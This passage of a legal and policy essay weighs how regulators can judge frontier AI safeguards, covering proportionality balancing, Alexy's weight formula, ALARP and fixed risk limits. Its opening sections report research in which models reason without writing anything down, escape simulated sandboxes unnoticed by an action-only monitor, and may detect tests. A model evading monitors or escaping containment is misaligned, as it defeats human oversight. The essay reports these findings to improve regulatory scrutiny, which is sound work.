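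*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down its reasoning. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that would take about 6. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down.

Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. The institute did not measure how often models leave things out without being told to.

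In another experiment, researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a program can reach. The monitor saw only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. But it refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of runs overall. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The institute tested a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards off.

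These results do not justify ignoring monitors, but a regulator should ask for new figures with each major release, including how the monitor performs when it cannot read the model's reasoning.

### Which company results can a regulator use?

A filter that runs as a separate program usually treats a request the same way in a test as in real use. The developer's count of blocked requests can therefore be fairly reliable if the test requests resemble real ones. A test of whether a model will leave its sandbox is much less reliable, because the model may detect the test and behave differently. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges that fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits each have shortcomings, which is a reason to compare their results.

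A second set of tests helps only if it fails for different reasons than the first. If the developer's tests and the regulator's each miss 30% of serious flaws, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 9% will get past both. The figure may stay close to 30% if the regulator just rereads the developer's results, or if the model detects both sets of tests.

A regulator could reduce this problem by comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did. It could also run the same test with different descriptions of its purpose. If the results change a lot, no version of the test should count as strong evidence that the model is safe.

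A court that defers to a regulator may also be deferring to an outside expert whose findings the regulator accepted, and who relied on data that the developer selected. Four bodies would then appear to have approved a safeguard that only one had tested. In *TU München*, for example, the Commission followed a group of experts who lacked the knowledge to advise it. A judge should ask who did the test before giving weight to a finding.

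### What experts cannot settle

Judges and regulators have good reasons to defer to technical experts. A judge who tried to redo a technical evaluation would probably do it badly, and it would take months. In June 2026, Anthropic trained and deployed a new filter for Fable 5 in under three weeks. A regulator who insisted on reproducing every result before deployment would leave users with the old filter, or with no model, in the meantime.

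Technical answers often contain choices about values. The zero in the American nuclear regulator's table was partly a decision about how to treat an unknown, though it looked like a measurement. AI developers make similar decisions when they define a "serious" misuse attempt or judge how large a difference between two filters' scores is negligible. An engineer has no special authority to decide how many biology students it is acceptable to block. A regulator who receives only a single risk score may not notice that anyone made such a choice.

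One way to handle this is to break a developer's conclusion into parts and make it earn trust for each one separately.

| What the developer tells the regulator | Kind of judgment | What would justify accepting it |
|---|---|---|
| The filter stops 95 of 100 rephrased questions | Measurement | The questions and results, so that another team can repeat the test |
| Attackers will not find a way round it for six months | Prediction | The assumptions, and how the developer's past predictions turned out |
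| The remaining risk is acceptable | Value judgment | Nothing the developer can disclose, because the regulator has to decide this under the law |

This is close to what EU judges already require of regulators. They defer to a decision if the authority examined the evidence carefully, heard the people affected and explained its reasons well enough for others to check them. The ECB's case shows that such a duty need not stop an expert body from acting, since the bank met the German demand within three months and went on buying bonds. The case also shows how easily the duty can become a formality, since Parliament declared itself satisfied within weeks and the public could not read the confidential documents.

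Disclosure can do harm too. A published list of the questions that get past a filter would help attackers, so the developer can give the list to the regulator and an outside team under a duty of confidentiality, and publish only the method and the overall results. Disclosure can also give a regulator too much to read. The agency in the Utah railway case produced its 3,600 pages by trying to satisfy every possible critic. It is more useful for the developer to state briefly which assumptions would change the conclusion if they were wrong.

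Someone also has to be able to understand what the developer discloses. Mendes (2023) argues that the law should support forms of accountability outside the courts. This makes sense for AI because few judges could find a flaw in a monitoring test, while a rival laboratory, a university group or the scientific panel might. Regulators in small countries and American states could share these reviewers instead of each trying to hire their own.

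In an emergency, the regulator may have to trust the developer's figures before anyone can check them. The regulator can accept them for a few weeks, set a date by which the developer must hand over the data, and treat the safeguard as unproven if the developer misses that date.

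## Is balancing just the decision-maker's preference?

A regulator cannot learn from engineers whether a developer's residual risk is acceptable, and many legal scholars doubt that the proportionality test can settle the question either. They say that a judge who "weighs" a burden against a benefit has no standard for comparing them and simply announces a preference. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas wrote that without rational standards, weighing happens "either arbitrarily or unreflectively". Robert Alexy's weight formula is the best-known attempt to prove him wrong.

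### Light, moderate or serious

*On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) starts from the rule that the more a measure harms one right or principle, the more important it must be to satisfy the competing one. A judge therefore grades the harm on each side as light, moderate or serious, and compares the grades.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court weighed a restriction against a risk when it considered health warnings on tobacco. It judged the duty to print warnings a light restriction on companies' freedom to do business, whereas a tobacco ban would have been a serious one. Because the dangers of smoking were serious, the court found it obvious that the warnings were justified.

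A harder case involved *Titanic*, a satirical magazine that called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born Murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him DM 12,000. The Constitutional Court considered the award a serious interference with free expression. The first insult was part of a running joke that gave several people silly surnames, so it injured the officer moderately at most and could not justify damages. The second humiliated him because of his disability. That injury was serious too, and the judges upheld the lower court's decision on it.

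To grade the officer's side, the judges had to imagine what would happen to him if the magazine paid nothing. An AI regulator would similarly grade a filter's importance by the harm expected without it.

### The weight formula

Alexy turns these comparisons into arithmetic:

W<sub>i,j</sub> = (I<sub>i</sub> × W<sub>i</sub> × R<sub>i</sub>) ÷ (I<sub>j</sub> × W<sub>j</sub> × R<sub>j</sub>)

The letter i marks the principle the measure restricts, such as users' freedom to get answers, and j marks the principle it protects, such as public safety.

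| Symbol | Meaning | Values |
|---|---|---|
| I<sub>i</sub> | Intensity: how badly the measure harms the restricted principle | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| I<sub>j</sub> | Intensity: how badly the protected principle would suffer without the measure | Light 1, moderate 2, serious 4 |
| W<sub>i</sub>, W<sub>j</sub> | Abstract weight: how important each principle is in general, before anyone looks at the case | 1, 2 or 4 |
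| R<sub>i</sub>, R<sub>j</sub> | Reliability: how good the evidence is for each side's factual claims | Reliable 1, plausible 1/2, not evidently false 1/4 |
| W<sub>i,j</sub> | Concrete weight of the restricted principle in this case | Above 1, it wins; below 1, the protected principle wins; exactly 1 is a tie |

Life, for example, has a higher abstract weight than the general freedom to do as one likes. When the two abstract weights are equal, they cancel out.

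Alexy's numbers only illustrate the structure of balancing. The real inputs are judgments that someone has to defend, and he doesn't think judges can measure rights to a decimal place. He allows a finer scale of nine grades, from very light to very serious, with values that double at each step from 1 to 256. On that scale, life imprisonment for throwing a cigar stub into the street scores 256 to 1 against the state. He prefers doubling to counting from 1 to 9 because he thinks the force of a right grows at an increasing rate as an interference gets worse.

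### A filter justified by weak evidence

Suppose a regulator wants a developer to install a filter that would block many biology questions. The burden on users is moderate (2) and certain (1), so it scores 2 × 1 = 2. The filter is meant to stop people from getting help with a dangerous virus. That harm is serious, but the best evidence is a scenario that nobody has refuted. If the abstract weights are equal, the result depends on how good that evidence is.

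| Evidence that the model would help | Harm | Burden | Burden ÷ harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not evidently false | 4 × 1/4 = 1 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 | The burden wins |
| Plausible | 4 × 1/2 = 2 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1 | Tie |
| Reliable | 4 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 1/2 | Safety wins |

The regulator should not order the filter on the weakest evidence of danger. If a laboratory trial then makes the danger plausible, the cases for and against the order are equally strong. If further trials confirm the danger, the order is justified.

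The table is useful because it shows an opponent exactly what to dispute, but small changes to the numbers can change its results. If life has an abstract weight of 4 and the freedom to get answers has a weight of 2, the first row becomes a tie. If the grades run 1, 2, 3 instead of 1, 2, 4, the plausible harm scores 1.5, and the burden outweighs it instead of tying with it. Riehm, a critic of the formula, objects that Alexy's method of building his scales is not transparent.

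The formula can also be used to work backwards from a verdict. Germany's Constitutional Court upheld the country's criminal ban on cannabis although the evidence that the ban was needed was only plausible. On the three-grade scale, the harm prevented could then score no more than 4 × 1/2 = 2. Alexy infers that the ban interfered with liberty at most moderately, since a serious interference would have outweighed the harm prevented. Even if the grade was merely derived from the verdict, as a sceptic will say, the exercise shows what a defender of the judgment has to believe. Someone who considers a criminal ban a serious interference can therefore see where the disagreement lies.

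### Does this conflict with precaution?

The formula discounts harms whose evidence is weak, but this conflicts with the precautionary principle less than it seems to, because the discount is limited. A serious harm supported by only the weakest evidence still scores 1, the same as a light but certain burden. A narrow filter that hardly anyone notices would impose such a burden, so the two would tie, and Alexy treats a tie as leaving the legislature free to choose. Lawmakers could therefore require the filter on the grounds that nobody can rule the danger out, which was Anthropic's reason for adding one in May 2025.

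With heavier safeguards, the three-grade scale does produce a conflict, mainly because "serious" is its highest grade, so a pandemic and a crippling injury to one person both score 4. On the nine-grade scale, a very serious harm scores 256. After the discount for the weakest evidence it still scores 64, well above the 16 for a middling burden. A regulator responsible for catastrophic risks should use the nine-grade scale, because the difference between serious and catastrophic harm matters most to its decisions.

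The formula also has no separate term for likelihood. R measures how good the evidence is, so a well-documented one-in-a-million chance of harm gets the highest reliability score. The regulator has to account for the low probability when grading the harm, and Alexy's scale does not specify how.

### Do rights lose their priority?

Alexy's *Constitutional Rights, Balancing, and Rationality* reports two objections from Habermas. The first is that balancing is irrational and strips rights of their force. The second is that it replaces the question of what is right with something that is neither correct nor incorrect. The loss of force is more troubling. A right is supposed to protect people even when everyone else would gain by overriding it. If a judge may weigh that gain, every right gives way if the gain is large enough, and its holder is entitled only to have their interests counted. Suppose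 a developer's staff read all of its customers' conversations about their health, and this helps to catch one more poisoner. A balancing approach treats the customers' privacy as one factor to weigh against that benefit.

Alexy replies that judges give reasons for their grades, which others can examine, so the process is neither arbitrary nor unreflective. He also argues that some interferences, such as publicly humiliating a disabled man, are so grave that hardly any reason could justify them. His reply answers the charge of irrationality fairly well. It answers the objection about priority less well, because "hardly any" still allows exceptions and the protection depends on a judge giving the interference the top grade.

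Most disputes about AI safeguards do not raise this problem, because interests such as a developer's lost revenue or a programmer's wish for a faster answer have no special moral priority. The problem does arise when safeguards involve reading private conversations or turning people away because of their nationality. A regulator should treat privacy and equal treatment as limits on what it may demand, and should not override them for a slightly better detection rate.

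But giving rights priority would not settle how much residual risk is acceptable, because the people a misused model might kill have rights too. If the right to life overrode every other consideration, nobody could sell a product that might kill someone, including frontier models and cars.

### Moral questions that look like measurements

Tsakyrakis's *Proportionality: An Assault on Human Rights?* (2008) calls the test a "misguided quest for precision and objectivity" and argues that courts should face the moral issues directly. He objects that weighing lets in reasons that should not count at all. Austrian authorities banned a film they considered blasphemous, although a private cinema was showing it only to people who chose to watch. The European Court of Human Rights weighed free expression against the religious feelings of people who objected to the film. Tsakyrakis would have given those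 feelings no weight. Asking how offended people were skips the question of whether their offence can ever justify censorship.

Möller (2012), in *Proportionality: Challenging the critics*, replies that the test already includes that question. Protecting people from the mere existence of a film they don't have to watch is probably not a legitimate aim, so the ban could have failed at the first step. If the judges got this wrong, they applied the test badly, but that is no reason to abandon the test, just as one philosopher's poor theory of justice is no reason to give up on justice. Möller also denies that the test is morally neutral, because a judge cannot decide whether a reason is strong enough to outweigh a right without making a moral argument. *Proportionality as a Standard of Rights Review* similarly accepts that some kinds of balancing are objectionable but denies that proportionality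 requires them.

Möller's defence is logically sound, but it is a little too convenient, because no bad decision could ever count against the test. In practice, officials who are busy measuring may overlook the moral question, and this danger is greater with AI than in most court cases. In the earlier comparison of filters, moving from option B to option D blocked 7,500 more legitimate requests for each extra misuse attempt stopped. That figure depends on someone having decided which requests were legitimate. The regulator should not count it as a burden when a stalker gets no help tracking a former partner, or when a developer loses customers who wanted to write fraudulent emails. It has to exclude such losses, and explain why, before it counts anything.

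### No common scale

The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia compared balancing to judging whether a line is longer than a rock is heavy. The legal scholars Timothy Endicott and Francisco Urbina have developed this problem, which philosophers call incommensurability. Four prevented attacks and 30,000 blocked questions have no common unit. Suppose a regulator cannot say which matters more, and an engineer then reduces the blocked questions to 29,000. If the two sides had been equal, the prevented attacks would now outweigh the blocked questions. Most people would still be unsure, which suggests that the two sides were never equal. Urbina adds that if judges give up measuring and just reason morally, the test no longer gives them much legal guidance.

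Defenders of balancing have given several answers:

- Alexy says judges do not compare an insult with DM 12,000. They compare how much each matters under the constitution, and this shared point of view, with a rough scale, is enough.
- Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, compares only the margins, meaning the social importance of the extra benefit and that of preventing the extra harm to the right.
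- The Brazilian scholar Virgílio Afonso da Silva argues that two values can lack a common unit while people can still rank particular options. A huge gain in one can clearly outweigh a trivial loss in the other.
- Möller points out that a common unit would not always help. Killing one person for organs that would save five puts lives on both sides, and it is still wrong.

*Logic of Proportionality* supports da Silva's answer with evidence from psychology that people, like other animals, can process approximate magnitudes without using numbers.

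Barak's answer is the most useful for company safeguards. When choosing among options on the burden–effectiveness frontier, the regulator needs to compare only the extra protection and the extra burden of moving from one to the next. Da Silva's answer works for lopsided choices, such as a filter that prevents an epidemic and makes a few students rephrase their questions, but it does not help with close ones. Alexy's is the hardest to transfer because judges share a constitution, whereas a developer's accountant and a stranger worried about a virus have no agreed point of view. The AI Act lists both protecting health and supporting innovation among its purposes, but does not specify how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

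### Who should strike the balance?

Grégoire Webber, another critic, thinks balancing takes work away from legislatures. Constitutions state rights briefly, and he argues that elected lawmakers should complete them by deciding where free speech or privacy ends. A court that balances treats each such decision as an infringement of a right that the legislature must justify. Voters who disagree about where a right ends then have to persuade judges, whom they cannot remove.

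Part of Alexy's answer is that when both sides get the same grade, the legislature chooses. How much he concedes here depends on the scale, since three grades produce more ties than nine. Duarte goes further in *Una vez más*, arguing that the laws of balancing only limit discretion and that Alexy's formula wrongly treats them as rules for picking the better option. *Los límites conceptuales de la fórmula positivista del peso de David Duarte* objects that Duarte's alternative formula fully faces the problem of incommensurability.

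In AI, Webber's objection applies to companies rather than judges. Lawmakers left most of the balance open in the AI Act, and under the Code of Practice each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so unelected people strike the balance first. This is a reason for the regulator to review those criteria closely and for parliaments to be more specific.

Someone also has to have the final say when a safety measure's benefit and burden are equal. If a regulator finds that the benefit of an extra filter only equals its burden, it has not shown that the developer's safeguards are inadequate without that filter. The developer should then decide whether to add it, unless the statute gives that decision to the regulator.

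### Do facts or politics decide?

*Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, 2016) tested how far the doctrine constrains the people who use it. The participants were 331 Israeli legal experts. Half were studying for a master's degree in law, and most of the others were practising lawyers. Each read one of 16 versions of a plan for the army to kill suspected terrorists in Gaza. The versions combined four purposes with four levels of danger to other people's rights. The experts answered a question on each step of the test, then gave an overall judgment. They also placed themselves on a political scale, which in Israel largely separates hawks from doves on the conflict with the Palestinians.

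The facts affected approval, which rose by 20 percentage points when the aim was to prevent an attack rather than punish a past one, and by about 24 points when the target's car was outside the city, where fewer bystanders were at risk. Other facts that should have mattered, including the severity of the expected attack, had no detectable effect. That should worry anyone who hopes officials will adjust AI safeguards to the size of the danger, although the researchers suspect that the wording or the sample size may explain it.

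Politics made at least as much difference. On average, 91% of hawks judged a plan proportionate, compared with 78% of people in the centre and 52% of doves. The 39-point gap between hawks and doves is about as large as the gap between the most and least dangerous versions of the plan. Despite this gap, both groups responded to the facts in much the same way.

Going through every step made people stricter but not more neutral. About 76% approved the plan on the balancing question alone, and about 45% approved it when it had to pass all the steps. The paper also describes this drop as 24 points, which doesn't match these percentages. The full test didn't make the experts more responsive to the facts, and politics influenced its result at least as much as it influenced the answer to the balancing question.

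This was a single experiment, using imaginary cases on an unusually divisive subject. The researchers could assign the facts at random but not participants' politics, so some other difference between hawks and doves may explain part of the gap. Even so, the facts moved people of every political persuasion, so balancing was not merely preference. It was not neutral either, even with the ordered steps.

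### How much do experts agree?

Researchers in the same programme also studied how closely experts agree. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* (2019) summarises a study of 289 academics who specialise in the ethics or law of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. They judged how many civilian deaths would be acceptable in an attack on an enemy headquarters and in one on a small airbase.

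Academics and officers both allowed more deaths for the more valuable target, as the doctrine requires, while the public did not distinguish between the two targets. But the experts disagreed widely with one another. For the headquarters, the academics' median answer was 125 deaths, and the middle half of their answers spanned 450. The officers' median was 50, and the middle half of their answers spanned 183. Irrelevant details, such as the order of the questions or a number mentioned beforehand, influenced the academics as much as the public, though not the officers.

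Deciding how many blocked researchers are too many raises the same kind of question, so a regulator should not leave that decision to one official. It could ask several officials to grade the harm and the burden separately before they discuss the case. If their grades are far apart, the law gives too little guidance, and the regulator would miss this if it only averaged the grades.

The wording of the question also affects the answer. *Necessity or balancing* (Steiner, Netzer and Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2022) reports an experiment in which 322 lawyers and law students considered a proposal to limit suspects' rights for the sake of public safety. Those who applied the necessity test rejected it more often than those who applied the balancing test. An official who asks whether a filter is necessary may therefore be more likely to reject it than one who asks whether it is worth the burden. Rejecting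 the filter would help the virologist whose questions it blocks, but it might harm the public.

Some evidence suggests that signing a simple declaration can reduce the effect of decision-makers' preferences. In a Polish experiment with 1,651 people, participants were much more likely to approve a protest by a group whose politics they shared. This bias shrank if they first read and signed a declaration promising to be impartial or to give constitutional rights proper weight. In a smaller experiment, hiding the group's identity until late in the process did not help. The participants were not officials, so a regulator should try the declaration but not rely on it.

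### What six courts do

Precedents, colleagues and appeals restrain real judges. *Proportionality in Action* (2020), edited by Kremnitzer, Steiner and Lang, examines how the highest courts of Canada, Germany, India, Israel, Poland and South Africa apply the proportionality test. Scholars from each country answered the same questionnaire. For a large sample of judgments, they recorded the right at stake, the result at each step of the test and the outcome. They also studied the judges' reasoning.

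*Proportionality Analysis by the German Federal Constitutional Court*, a chapter in the book, reports that the vast majority of measures that fail in Germany do so at balancing. Measures rarely fail at an earlier step, and when one does, the court still goes on to balancing in half of the cases. But in most of the six countries, measures that fail usually fail both necessity and balancing, according to the Israel Democracy Institute's summary. Some courts leave a step undecided, or criticise a measure at one step but let it pass, then count the criticism against it at a later step.

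*Comparative and Empirical Insights into Judicial Practice* defends this looser practice, arguing that courts should let the steps inform one another, provided they take each one seriously. Judges seem to like the flexibility of balancing but dislike resting a judgment on it alone, because that looks political.

This weakens a common defence of the test, that its earlier steps settle most cases before balancing. The steps are still useful, because a finding that a milder measure was available gives the losing side something specific to contest, even if the judges also had the balance in mind. An AI regulator should therefore publish its comparison of filters at the necessity step separately from its balancing.

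### Combining probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but does not specify how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, August 2026) compares several ways to do so.

The most familiar way to combine probability and severity is expected risk, which multiplies the probability of each harm by its severity and adds up the results. Another way is to rank cases by one factor first and consider the other only for cases above a threshold. Which factor comes first can change the result, as these invented figures show.

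| Model | Harm | Chance in a year | People seriously injured if it happens | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Helps someone start an epidemic | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 10 |
| B | Gives bad medical advice | 1 in 2 | 100 | 50 |

A regulator that acts on expected risks above 20 will pursue B and ignore A. One that starts with probability will also never consider A. One that looks first at harms to more than 10,000 people will select A, and only then pay for research into how likely the epidemic is.

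Gasiola and colleagues think expected risk alone does not fit the Act. Multiplying probability by severity can make an extreme but unlikely harm look minor, and the result leaves out both the benefits of an AI system and the burden of regulating it. They propose a balancing analysis with four inputs: the expected risk without regulation, the benefits of the system's purpose, the reduction in risk from regulation, and the costs of regulation to companies and regulators. The regulator then chooses the lowest risk class that keeps the overall risk acceptable.

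They combine this with a severity-first approach, which they find implicit in the Act. The Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, with exceptions, because this gravely affects people's rights, and the ban doesn't depend on a calculation of probability. The Act also classifies uses as high-risk based on the severity of their effects, then lets a company show that its system poses no significant risk. The argument is about AI systems with particular uses, such as software that sorts job applications. But the Act defines risk the same way throughout, and the approach suits frontier models well because nobody can yet estimate the probability of the worst harms.

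Considering severity first also eases the conflict between the weight formula and precaution. Under the formula, weak evidence immediately reduces the weight given to a grave harm. A regulator that starts with severity instead lists the harm and looks for better evidence before discounting it. But someone can invent a catastrophe for almost any capable model, so severity should decide only what the regulator investigates.

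### When companies choose the method

A company that picks its own method for assessing risk can make the risk look small without making the model any safer, which Gasiola and colleagues call "risk hacking". One way is to report the probability of a narrowly defined event. Suppose the chance that any one conversation leads to serious harm is one in a billion, and people have a billion conversations with the model each year. The company can truthfully report a risk of one in a billion per conversation, even though the chance of at least one such harm during the year is about 63%.

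Another way is to avoid looking for harms. A company that counts only the harms it has observed will report a probability of zero if it has observed none, so it has a reason to collect little data. Even if it checks 1,000 conversations and finds no harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000. When the data are poor, the company can also choose between a cautious estimate and an optimistic one.

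The weight formula offers similar opportunities. In the biology filter example, a developer can win what would otherwise be a tie by persuading the regulator to call the evidence "not evidently false" instead of "plausible". Companies that write their own criteria under the Code can also do this to some extent.

Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for estimates under several interpretations, because none is right for every purpose. The regulator should also fix the event, the period and the scale before seeing any results. If a safeguard looks adequate per conversation but inadequate per year, the regulator has to say which figure counts. If a single occurrence is enough to do the damage, it should use the yearly figure.

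## Would fixed risk limits or cost rules work better?

Lawmakers could prevent some of these disputes by setting a standard before a company assesses anything, either a maximum risk or a rule for how much a developer must spend to reduce risk. Regulators of mines, power stations and medical devices have used such standards for decades, and judges use a similar one to decide whether someone was careless.

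| Standard | What a developer would have to do | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| ALARP | Reduce the risk until going further would cost grossly more than it gains | The company first, then the regulator and the courts |
| As far as possible | Reduce the risk as far as technology allows, whatever the cost | In practice, the bodies that write technical standards |
| Fixed limit | Keep the risk below a stated level | Lawmakers, a regulator or the company itself |
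| Reasonable care | Take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent | A judge or jury, usually after the harm |
| State of the art | Match what other good developers do | The industry |

Someone still has to make a value judgment under all five, but they differ over who makes it and how openly.

### ALARP and gross disproportion

ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable". The leading case is *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), which followed a miner's death in the collapse of an underground roadway. Lord Justice Asquith weighed the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avoid it. A mine owner could leave out a precaution only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, so a precaution was still compulsory if its burden only slightly outweighed the risk.

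*Legislation and proportionality*, an article in the trade magazine SHP, points out that *Edwards* was not a criminal case and is older than Britain's main workplace safety law, the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the Act, still treats *Edwards* as the key case. HSE acknowledges in its guidelines for inspectors that the courts have given little other guidance.

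HSE has no formula for deciding when a disproportion is gross. Some of its inspectors use rules of thumb that come from HSE's evidence to an inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, not from Parliament or a court. Under these rules, a company may have to spend up to three times the value of the benefit to protect its workers. For the public, the factor is two when the risk is low and ten when it is high.

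HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* describes a chemical plant where an explosion would kill 20 people and injure 340. The chance of an explosion is 1 in 100,000 a year, and the plant will run for 25 years. At 2003 values of about £1.3 million per death and smaller sums per injury, removing the risk is worth only £9,283. If that figure is multiplied by ten, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000.

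ALARP matters most for risks in a middle range. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, the regulator suggested where that range begins and ends:

- A yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the benefits.
- A yearly risk below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable, and HSE usually asks for nothing more unless a reasonably practicable measure is available.
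- An accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance is above 1 in 5,000 a year.

HSE based the last figure on industrial sites at Canvey Island in the Thames, where ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. It calls all these figures guidelines. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance but did not intend to change the principles behind the ranges (HSE, 2025).

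ALARP has also survived a challenge under EU law. A directive requires employers to ensure their workers' safety, and the European Commission argued that Britain had breached it by requiring this only "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE treats as the same test as ALARP. The European Court of Justice rejected the claim in June 2007 (case C-127/05), which allowed Britain to keep ALARP but did not recommend it to others. HSE's news release, *European Court supports UK safety laws* (2007), welcomed the ruling as upholding a key element of British law. The Inner Temple Library's summary, *Commission of the European Communities v. United Kingdom* (2007), suggests the Court decided only that the directive did not make employers liable without fault and that the Commission had not established that the British wording breached it.

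Two features of ALARP suit frontier models. It favours safety more strongly as the risk grows, and HSE ignores whether a particular company can afford a precaution, so a developer could not use a small budget to justify a weak filter.

A serious flaw in HSE's approach is that it counts only the company's own costs, and not the burden on users, when a company argues that a precaution is too expensive. If a filter blocked a virologist's work for a month, HSE's approach would ignore the delay unless the developer lost money too. This makes sense in a factory, where a guard on a machine rarely burdens anyone outside. HSE does count lost convenience and consumer choice when it compares options for new regulations, and an AI regulator would need to do the same when it judges a company.

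The factor of ten is also less cautious than it looks. In the earlier example of the $10 billion accident, plausible estimates of its likelihood differed by a factor of 100, so a developer who chose the lowest could cancel out the whole safety bias and still have a tenfold advantage.

### As far as possible

A stricter rule would ignore cost. The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have made providers of high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, reduce risks "as far as possible". *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argues that this standard is unworkable and that companies would stop reducing risks at an arbitrary point. A developer can always add another safeguard, so it cannot tell from the rule when it has done enough.

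In 2010 the European Commission objected to an international standard for medical devices that treated reducing risk "as far as possible" like reducing it "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which allows costs to be weighed. The revised version left no room for economic considerations. The organisations that certify devices then complained that nobody knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants advised manufacturers to put their cost calculations in a separate document, and companies apparently kept weighing costs without showing how they did it.

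Taken literally, the rule would keep every frontier model off the market. In practice a regulator would demand less, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino expect it to accept whatever technical standards or industry practice happen to provide.

They prefer reasonableness, which requires a company to weigh the risk against a precaution's cost and its effect on the product's usefulness. They concede that "as far as possible" is a useful warning to reckless companies, and that a company deciding what is reasonable will tend to resolve doubts in favour of lower costs. They therefore want regulators and affected people to help make these judgments, and suggest ALARP as a compromise because it favours safety.

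I find their case against the strict rule convincing, though "arbitrary" overstates the difference between the two.

ALARP has no natural stopping point either, because somebody has to choose the factor. But with ALARP, a critic can see that the chosen factor is, say, three and argue that it should be ten.

The final Act only partly follows their advice. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires providers to reduce risks "in as far as technically feasible" through design and development. It also requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges. Parliament had proposed "reasonably judged to be acceptable". The final text drops "reasonably" from that phrase and uses it in another paragraph, which limits the article to risks a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or technical information.

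Teichmann nevertheless reads ALARP into the Act, arguing in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must reduce risk until going further would be grossly disproportionate. The Act's text gives this reading limited support. "Acceptable" is broad enough to allow it, and Article 9 mentions an "appropriate balance", though that phrase concerns how a provider carries out the Act's requirements together. The article doesn't mention cost or gross disproportion. "Technically feasible" is also closer to "physically possible" than to "reasonably practicable", two phrases that Asquith contrasted in *Edwards*. A court could adopt ALARP as a sensible way to decide what is acceptable, but the same words would also allow it to adopt plain cost-benefit analysis.

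Article 9 does not apply to frontier models as such, so the AI Office can choose a different standard for their developers' duty to mitigate risk.

### A number that nobody may exceed

The best-known judgment on how much risk a society must accept sets no numerical limit, although a fixed limit looks like the clearest alternative to balancing. In 1978 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered the law used to license a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar. The law required the precautions called for by the state of science and technology. The Court held that lawmakers did not have to exclude every possible danger, because requiring this would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost all licensing of technology. It said that all citizens had to bear any uncertainty beyond the reach of "practical reason".

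In Kalkar, the Court accepted that the public must bear some residual risk, but only after the operator had taken the precautions that current science required. It also stressed that parliament had made the basic decision to allow nuclear power. An AI developer could cite the case to defend a weak filter, but pointing out that nothing is perfectly safe meets neither condition.

A risk limit set for one industry can allow far more deaths when a regulator applies it to another. Under HSE's figures, a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 may be tolerable for people living near a power station. If an AI model imposed that risk on all 8 billion people, it would kill 800,000 a year. Even HSE's "broadly acceptable" level of 1 in a million would mean 8,000 deaths a year.

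The limit for accidents that kill 50 or more people works better, because it covers the whole event. But HSE applies it to one industrial site at a time. If 20 frontier models each carried a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of such an accident, the chance of at least one in 25 years would be about 10%. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the limit applied to each model, each company or the whole industry.

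Regulators also couldn't check compliance by waiting to see whether accidents happened. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 5,000 a year, they would need about 15,000 years of use without an accident, added up across comparable models. The risk figure would have to come from a chain of estimates that the developer would usually supply.

In 2024, Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that a developer first state how much risk is acceptable, then use that limit to set capability thresholds, meaning test results at which it must add safeguards. Day-to-day decisions would depend mainly on these thresholds, because testers can measure what a model can do far more reliably than they can estimate the chance of a disaster. For example, if analysts concluded that doubling novices' success at making a virus would push the risk over the limit, the developer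 would test whether its model doubled their success.

The Code's capability tiers work similarly, but each company writes its own. Koessler and her colleagues thought regulators should ultimately set the risk thresholds. That would stop a company from raising its limit when a profitable model reached it, but experts would still have to guess which test score corresponds to a tolerable risk.

### What a careful developer would do

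Negligence law asks what a reasonable person would have done. According to Fraser and Bello y Villarino, common-law judges consider the likelihood and severity of the harm, the cost of the precaution, and how much it would reduce the activity's usefulness. European principles of tort law add the expertise expected of the person, among other factors.

The American judge Learned Hand put part of this into a formula in *United States v Carroll Towing* (1947). A barge had broken loose in New York Harbor and sunk while its attendant was ashore. Hand reasoned that the owner was careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) was less than the probability of the accident (P) multiplied by the loss (L), or B < P × L.

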